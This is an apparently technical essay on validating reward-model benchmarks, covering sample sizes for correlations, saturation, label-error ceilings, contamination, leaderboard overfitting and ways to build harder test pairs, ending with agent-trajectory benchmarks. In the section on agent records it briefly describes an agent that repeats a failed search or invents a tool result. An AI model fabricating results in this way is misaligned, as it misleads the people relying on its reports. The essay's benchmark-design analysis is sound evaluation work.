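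A benchmark's score should be checked against the outcome it is claimed to predict. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared 24 reward models' RewardBench scores with their behavior on social questions. The rank correlation was 0.80 with accuracy on labeled tests of safety, moral norms and ethics, but −0.09 with the size of a model's gender bias. They tested the reward models themselves and trained no policies. Even so, a correlation with mathematics results would be weak evidence that a benchmark predicts fair treatment of men and women.

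The number of reward models determines how much a correlation can show. The next table assumes an observed correlation of r = 0.7 and independent reward models.

| Reward models | 95% interval around r = 0.7 | Smallest r that reaches p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.80 to 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 17 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.28 |
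| 113 | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.18 |

Ten versions of one reward model trained with different learning rates provide much less evidence than ten separate models. Resampling whole families of related models, instead of single models, gives a confidence interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

Noise in training lowers the measured correlation further. If half the variance between trained policies comes from chance differences between runs, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57. Repeating some runs with different random seeds would show how large this noise is, and whether differences as small as those among RewardBench 2's nine best policies exceed it.

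Deliberately bad reward models can confirm that a benchmark detects gross failures, but they should not count toward the main correlation, because developers choose between plausible candidates. Among those, the relation between score and outcome can be flat or even negative, as it was for RewardBench 2. Publishing every reward model's score and outcome lets readers recompute the correlation for the range they care about and check whether one model produces the whole trend, as Athene-RM-70B nearly does in PPE's correctness results.

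About 30 reward models of realistic quality are a sensible minimum for claiming that a benchmark predicts best-of-n results. The same number would be desirable for reinforcement learning, and using small policies makes that more practical. Showing that one benchmark predicts better than another requires more reward models. If two benchmarks had correlations of 0.55 and 0.21, measured on separate groups of reward models, each group would need about 50 models for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing both benchmarks on the same reward models reduces that number because much of the noise is then shared. A designer with fewer than about ten reward models should publish the individual results and make no claim about prediction.

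## Recognising saturation and building harder pairs

Even a well-validated benchmark becomes less informative as reward models improve. It is saturated once the best models all score near the maximum. The small differences that remain may come from chance, wrong labels or prior exposure to the test items, so the benchmark can still identify a poor reward model but can't reliably rank the good ones.

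### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

A score history should separate scalar reward models, which output only a number, from LLM judges and other generative models.

The largest jump for scalar models came in July 2025 with *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. An experimental version of the largest model also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Among generative models, *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a judge a reusable package of evaluation instructions. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a quick verdict and reasons at length only when its confidence is low.

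The table gives accuracies in per cent. The scalar scores from July 2025 all belong to the experimental Skywork model.

| Benchmark | First results | Scalar model, July 2025 | Judges and generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 (2024) | 97.8 | 93.9 (EvalPlanner, 2025), 92.0 (Fast-Slow, 2026) |
| RM-Bench | 70.1 (October 2024) | 96.0 | 83.9 (RM-R1, 2025), 91.5 (Skill-RM, June 2026) |
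| JudgeBench | 64.3 scalar, 75.4 judge (October 2024) | 81.7 | 80.9 (o3-mini, 2025), 93.5 (Kimi-K3, September 2026) |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.7 scalar, 77.2 judge (June 2025) | 86.5 | 82.1 (LMUnit, 2025), 85.0 (Skill-RM, June 2026) |

ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 90.4 is on the scale that later papers use. Its original total of 89.0 included the older preference test sets. Leaving those out and weighting the Safety subsets correctly gives 90.4.

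Kimi-K3's 93.5% comes from *JudgeProfile*, which tests judges on a held-out quarter of its data. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, so the test covered at most about 155 of them, and the margin of error is at least ±4 points.

Some of the progress comes from extra computation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.3% on RM-Bench when it answered immediately and 88.2% when it always reasoned first. On JudgeBench, its score rose from 65.1% to 72.4%. Yue and colleagues report that reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2, excluding the Ties set, from 57.0% to 67.6%. A developer who needs millions of scores during training, each using little compute, can't count on getting the accuracy of a slow judge.

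### Scores that change without a new model

Published scores for the same model can differ because researchers average them differently. The Skywork paper reports that o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 86.2% on JudgeBench. That figure weights the four subjects equally, so each of the 42 coding pairs counts almost four times as much as each of the 154 knowledge pairs. Weighting every pair equally gives 80.9% (283 of 350 correct).

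The choice of weighting changes which model comes first. The experimental Skywork model scores 83.4% to o3-mini's 86.2% when subjects count equally, but it leads when pairs count equally because it gets three more pairs right. Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that their models trail the best reasoning models on average, which holds only when subjects count equally. The comparison is also stricter for o3-mini, which acts as a judge and must be right in both orders of the responses.

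Other discrepancies are harder to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an RM-Bench score of 74.5% in the Skywork paper and 61.0% in the paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has scores of 64.7% and 72.1%. The 64.7% average includes an Easy accuracy of 70.5%, which is below the model's Normal accuracy of 74.2%. An Easy accuracy of 92.8% would bring the average to 72.1%, so the lower score may contain an error. A score history that mixes papers could show a change of 7 or 13 points in a model that nobody has altered. To measure progress, a designer should rerun a few old models with the same code as the new ones.

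### Signs of saturation

Researchers can check for saturation by testing whether the leading models still differ by more than the margin of error and whether other benchmarks separate them. The table shows five older scalar models from the Skywork paper.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
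| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 65.9 | 57.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 62.1 |

The first four models score within a point of each other on RewardBench, where the margin of error is also about one point, but they are almost 13 points apart on JudgeBench. RM-Mistral-7B trails QRM-Gemma by 13.5 points on RewardBench but beats it on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

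Liu, Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern among 31 leading open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes hardly changed. They advise against judging a reward model by any single benchmark.

Wrong labels set the other limit. If a perfect model disagreed with every label that Land and Bikel's audit found wrong or debatable, it would score about 97% on RewardBench, 95% on RM-Bench, 93% on JudgeBench and 92% on RewardBench 2. These ceilings are rough and probably a little low, because the audit slightly overestimates the share of bad labels.

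The experimental Skywork model is slightly above the estimated ceiling on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and Kimi-K3 is about level with it on JudgeBench. Further gains on these benchmarks would be hard to interpret without corrected labels. Developers still use the older sets. *RightDiff*, a November 2026 paper on training generative reward models, evaluates its models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Both are still useful for detecting when a model has become worse, but a half-point gain near the ceiling means little.

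### Contamination

Contamination, an overlap between test items and training data, can raise a reward model's score without improving its judgment. The reward model may have been trained on the same prompt, the same two responses and the same label, or on the same prompt with other responses. The language model it was built from may also have been trained on the question and its answer.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs are especially exposed to contamination because they come from PRM800K, a public collection of solutions that developers can use as training data. RM-Bench also takes its prompts from public sets, including MATH and HumanEval. Malik and colleagues point out that such prompts can also inflate the correlation between a benchmark and the test used to validate it, if the two share questions.

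To guard against contamination, Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with the first prompt of any benchmark item. About 23% of the examples flagged in this round were false alarms. Later they searched for shorter runs, down to five, and extended the search from prompts to both responses. A language model reviewed the new matches and found no real contamination.

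The shorter runs of words matter because many prompts, such as "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?", have fewer than 13 words. But a search for identical wording can still miss a paraphrase or a translation, and cleaning the preference data doesn't change what the base model has already been trained on.

Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the whole jump on RM-Bench. Suppose a model would truly score a, and has memorised the labels of a share c of the items. Its score is then

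$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

The best older scalar model in the Skywork comparison scored 75.4%, and the released 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 92.8%. If the new model were no better than the old one, it would have needed to memorise 71% of the items to reach that score. The searches for shared text make that implausible.

A reward model can also learn how a benchmark's items are made, even if it has never seen any of them. For example, its training data may contain errors that GPT-4o inserted in other answers, or many short correct responses next to long wrong ones. A search for shared text can't detect this. It could partly explain why the Skywork model agreed with so many of the labels that Land and Bikel flagged.

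### Related models and repeated selection

A long leaderboard can contain few independent attempts. RewardBench listed 166 reward models when Liu, Zeng and colleagues examined it. Of the top 20, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. They take this as a sign that open reward models and preference data had stagnated since September 2024. A new entry could gain a few tenths of a point by adjusting a successful model, which is weak evidence that the adjustment works elsewhere. Several teams modified the training loss of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, but the original still had the best average over seven benchmarks.

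Luck also inflates the top score among many attempts. If 166 equally good models made independent mistakes on RewardBench, the luckiest would score more than a point above its true accuracy. The real effect is smaller because related models share many mistakes, but developers add to it by trying many training runs before they submit one.

Choosing a training recipe by its benchmark scores can fit it to those benchmarks even when no test item enters the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared data curation methods partly by average score on their chosen benchmarks. *Patterning in Practice* goes further and uses RM-Bench to weight the training pairs. The version with the largest gain on Hard comparisons lost 1.4 points on RewardBench 2. RM-Bench was no longer an independent test of that model, so the second benchmark was essential.

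### Which benchmarks give a second opinion

A second benchmark is of little use for this purpose if it rewards the same habits as the first. Malik and colleagues compared five benchmarks on the 17 reward models they used for reinforcement learning, and found correlations from 0.89 to 0.98. The last column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out the three models trained on reversed labels, which scored badly on everything.

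| Pair of benchmarks | All 17 models | 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE, checked answers | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE, user votes | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| RewardBench and PPE, user votes | 0.94 | 0.26 |

Scores on the two RewardBench versions still correlate closely, but the correlation with user votes is much weaker. The pattern is similar for the 24 earlier scalar models in the Skywork paper, where RewardBench scores have a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 but only 0.31 with the average of the other five benchmarks. Excluding QRM-Gemma raises the lower correlation to 0.57.

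RewardBench 2 is therefore harder than RewardBench but not a very independent check on it. A developer who suspects that a model has adapted to RewardBench would learn more from PPE or JudgeBench, which different groups built from different material.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest that some outside models may have adapted to the first version. The published scores only weakly support this, because without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation for their own models is 0.90, close to the 0.87 for the outside ones.

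### Testing old leaders on new items

The most direct test of progress is a benchmark released after the model. The Skywork results look good at first. The released 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 76.7% for the best older scalar model, and the benchmark did not exist when Liu, Zeng and colleagues evaluated an early version of their data.

The RM-Bench gains don't come from a simple preference for plain answers either. The Skywork model scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard, compared with 92.1%, 80.0% and 54.0% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best older model. On PPE's tasks, every model in the Skywork series chose better answers as the number of candidates grew, except the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA.

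Two benchmarks from 2026 give a less favorable picture. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which compares complete records of AI agents using tools. The Skywork model scored 65.9% on it and INF-ORM 69.2%. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 67.0%, although it trails the Skywork model by almost 26 points on RM-Bench. On Long-form RewardBench, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of long responses, the Skywork model scored 71.5% and INF-ORM 72.7%.

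The long-form comparison needs caution because the paper's figures for the Skywork model are inconsistent. The model's subset scores imply a total of 72.9%, but the paper reports 71.5%. The paper also lists its RewardBench 2 score as 74.5%, while that benchmark's own table has 84.1%. With either total, the two models score about the same in the long-form comparison, although one leads the other by 17 points on RM-Bench.

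These results don't prove that the Skywork model had adapted to the older benchmarks. It has about a ninth as many parameters as INF-ORM, and its developers trained it on ordinary responses, not on agent records. The evidence is consistent with the model having really improved at judging the kind of short response that older benchmarks use, with limited transfer to other material. A fairer test of adaptation would rebuild RM-Bench with new prompts and the same procedure. If the Skywork model's lead also shrank on the new version, a change of task could not explain the smaller lead.

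### Sampling from a stronger generator

A benchmark of same-model pairs is the easiest kind to renew, because the designer can repeat the sampling with a newer model.

The main difficulty is finding enough mistakes. Suppose a designer wants 350 pairs and takes eight samples per question. If the generator is right 95% of the time on every question, the designer needs about 1,040 questions and 8,300 responses. At 99%, the designer needs about 4,500 questions and 36,000 responses. Each question also needs a reliable answer key, and writing thousands of new hard questions costs far more than generating the responses.

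Harder questions raise the yield but can bring back lucky guesses and differences in length, so designers should repeat the tests for surface cues with each new generator, even when the previous version passed.

### Using prompts that nobody has published

About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues obtained them with the users' consent through WildChat, a project that collects conversations with chatbots. They used classifiers and manual inspection to sort the prompts by subject and quality, then checked for overlap with 20 common evaluation sets. They kept 1,865 items from about 3,000 good prompts.

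New prompts rule out exact contamination only until someone publishes them. The other 30% of the items had less protection from the start, since the Safety prompts were already public and the researchers wrote the Ties questions with help from AI models. Fresh prompts also make labels less certain, because real questions rarely have answer keys.

Keeping some items private would make the protection last longer. If 400 of the 1,865 items stayed private, a reward model with 90% accuracy should score within roughly 3 points of its public score on the private part. A much higher public score would suggest contamination or tuning. The private part has to cover the same subjects in the same proportions, and somebody has to run submitted models on it.

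Validating a benchmark can take far more compute than scoring models on it. Scoring more than 160 models on RewardBench 2 took about 30 GPU hours, but the 17 reinforcement learning runs used to validate it took about 13,000. A designer who replaces most of a benchmark can't assume that the old validation still applies.

### Adding rejected responses

Adding two more wrong answers to each pair takes less work than finding new prompts, but much of the added difficulty comes from choosing among four responses instead of two. The released Skywork model scored 96.4% pairwise accuracy on RewardBench. If scores are normally distributed, a model with that accuracy would still get about 91% of the sets of four right. The extra responses, each of which needs a label, would lower its score by only about five points.

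### Keeping only the items that models fail

Filtering by failure gives low scores immediately, but it also concentrates wrong labels.

Filtering also puts some models at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose a reward model reliably ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and guesses on the other 20. It gets about ten wrong, and the designer keeps those. This model scores 0% on the new set, while an unrelated model that guesses on the same ten pairs scores about 50%. Close relatives of the filtering model will also do badly, which matters when most leading models share a base model or training data. A designer can reduce the problem by filtering with several unrelated models and leaving all of them out of the ranking.

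Disagreement between models is also an unreliable sign of difficulty. To study differences in taste, *JudgeProfile* selected the 11,524 of 50,013 pairs on which at least a third of the judges with a clear verdict took the minority side. A correctness benchmark built the same way would include many pairs with no correct choice.

Rechecking the selected items helps if the annotators have the right tools. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested this on training data by measuring how human curation changed a reward model's average benchmark score. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and what a good answer needs raised the gain to 1.1 points. With a detailed protocol, search engines and help from language models, the gain reached 3.2 points. The same resources should also help annotators decide whether a seemingly hard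 test item is actually mislabeled.

### Longer responses

Long responses are hard to judge because an error can be anywhere in several thousand words. Long-form RewardBench covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Its best published score is 74.9%, so there appears to be plenty of room for improvement.

Some of that headroom may come from unreliable labels. Outside the reasoning subset, GPT-4o wrote grading criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response beat each of three lower-scoring ones. Yet when GPT-4o picked the best of the four responses directly, it agreed with the label on only 46.5% of the question-answering items. It made this choice without the written criteria, which may explain some of the disagreement, but it disagreed too often for the labels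 to be a firm standard of correctness.

Scoring rules affect the difficulty too. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when it selected the best response and 40.8% when it rated each one separately, largely because a tied rating counts as a failure.

The main set also reintroduces length and model identity as possible clues to the label. It covers a broader range of work than JudgeBench, but a high score on it is weaker evidence that the reward model has found errors.

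Huang and colleagues control these cues much better in a separate test. They had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of each response, and a similar but correct or harmless statement at the same place in another copy. The two copies therefore have the same writer and differ mainly in the inserted statement. The full test has 7,200 pairs.

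GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and missed more errors in the middle than at the start or end. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was less affected by length but detected errors best near the end. A designer can use this method to vary difficulty without changing style, but its weakness is that every error is planted.

### Records of agents at work

Plan-RewardBench uses 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories rather than short answers. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and both trajectories in a pair are for the same task. One agent might notice that a search failed and change the query, while the other repeats the failed search or invents a result. The final message alone may not show which agent did better.

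Wang, Hu and colleagues control for several familiar cues. About 70% of the trajectories are natural runs, and the rest contain errors introduced by rules or small edits. In six of the seven subsets, the average lengths of chosen and rejected trajectories differ by no more than about 5%. To make some of the rejected trajectories, they took high-scoring ones and slightly changed the agent's text, leaving its recorded tool calls unchanged.

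The safety subset is the exception. Its chosen trajectories average 1,219 tokens and its rejected ones 2,233, probably because an agent that refuses a dangerous task stops earlier, so a rule that picks the shorter trajectory might do well there. The subset also has only 51 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of up to 14 points, but it counts for a seventh of the total score.

The labels come mainly from language models. Three model judges, none of which had generated any of the trajectories, scored each one, and further checks removed unclear cases. Two people then independently compared a sample of 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety. This is good agreement for such material, but judgements of planning quality are still less certain than the answer to a mathematics problem.

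Model identity remains a possible confound. Qwen-Plus supplied some of the natural trajectories and also scored highest overall as a judge, at 70.0%. The paper's results don't show whether judging its own trajectories raised or lowered that score. Separate scores for pairs with and without a Qwen-Plus trajectory would answer this.

The new format also adds a new surface cue, the number of tool calls. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that when a task needed no tools, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. They call this effort bias, and it resembles the preference for long answers in chat. An audit of agent records should therefore include a rule that always picks the trajectory with more tool calls, and another that always picks the one with fewer.
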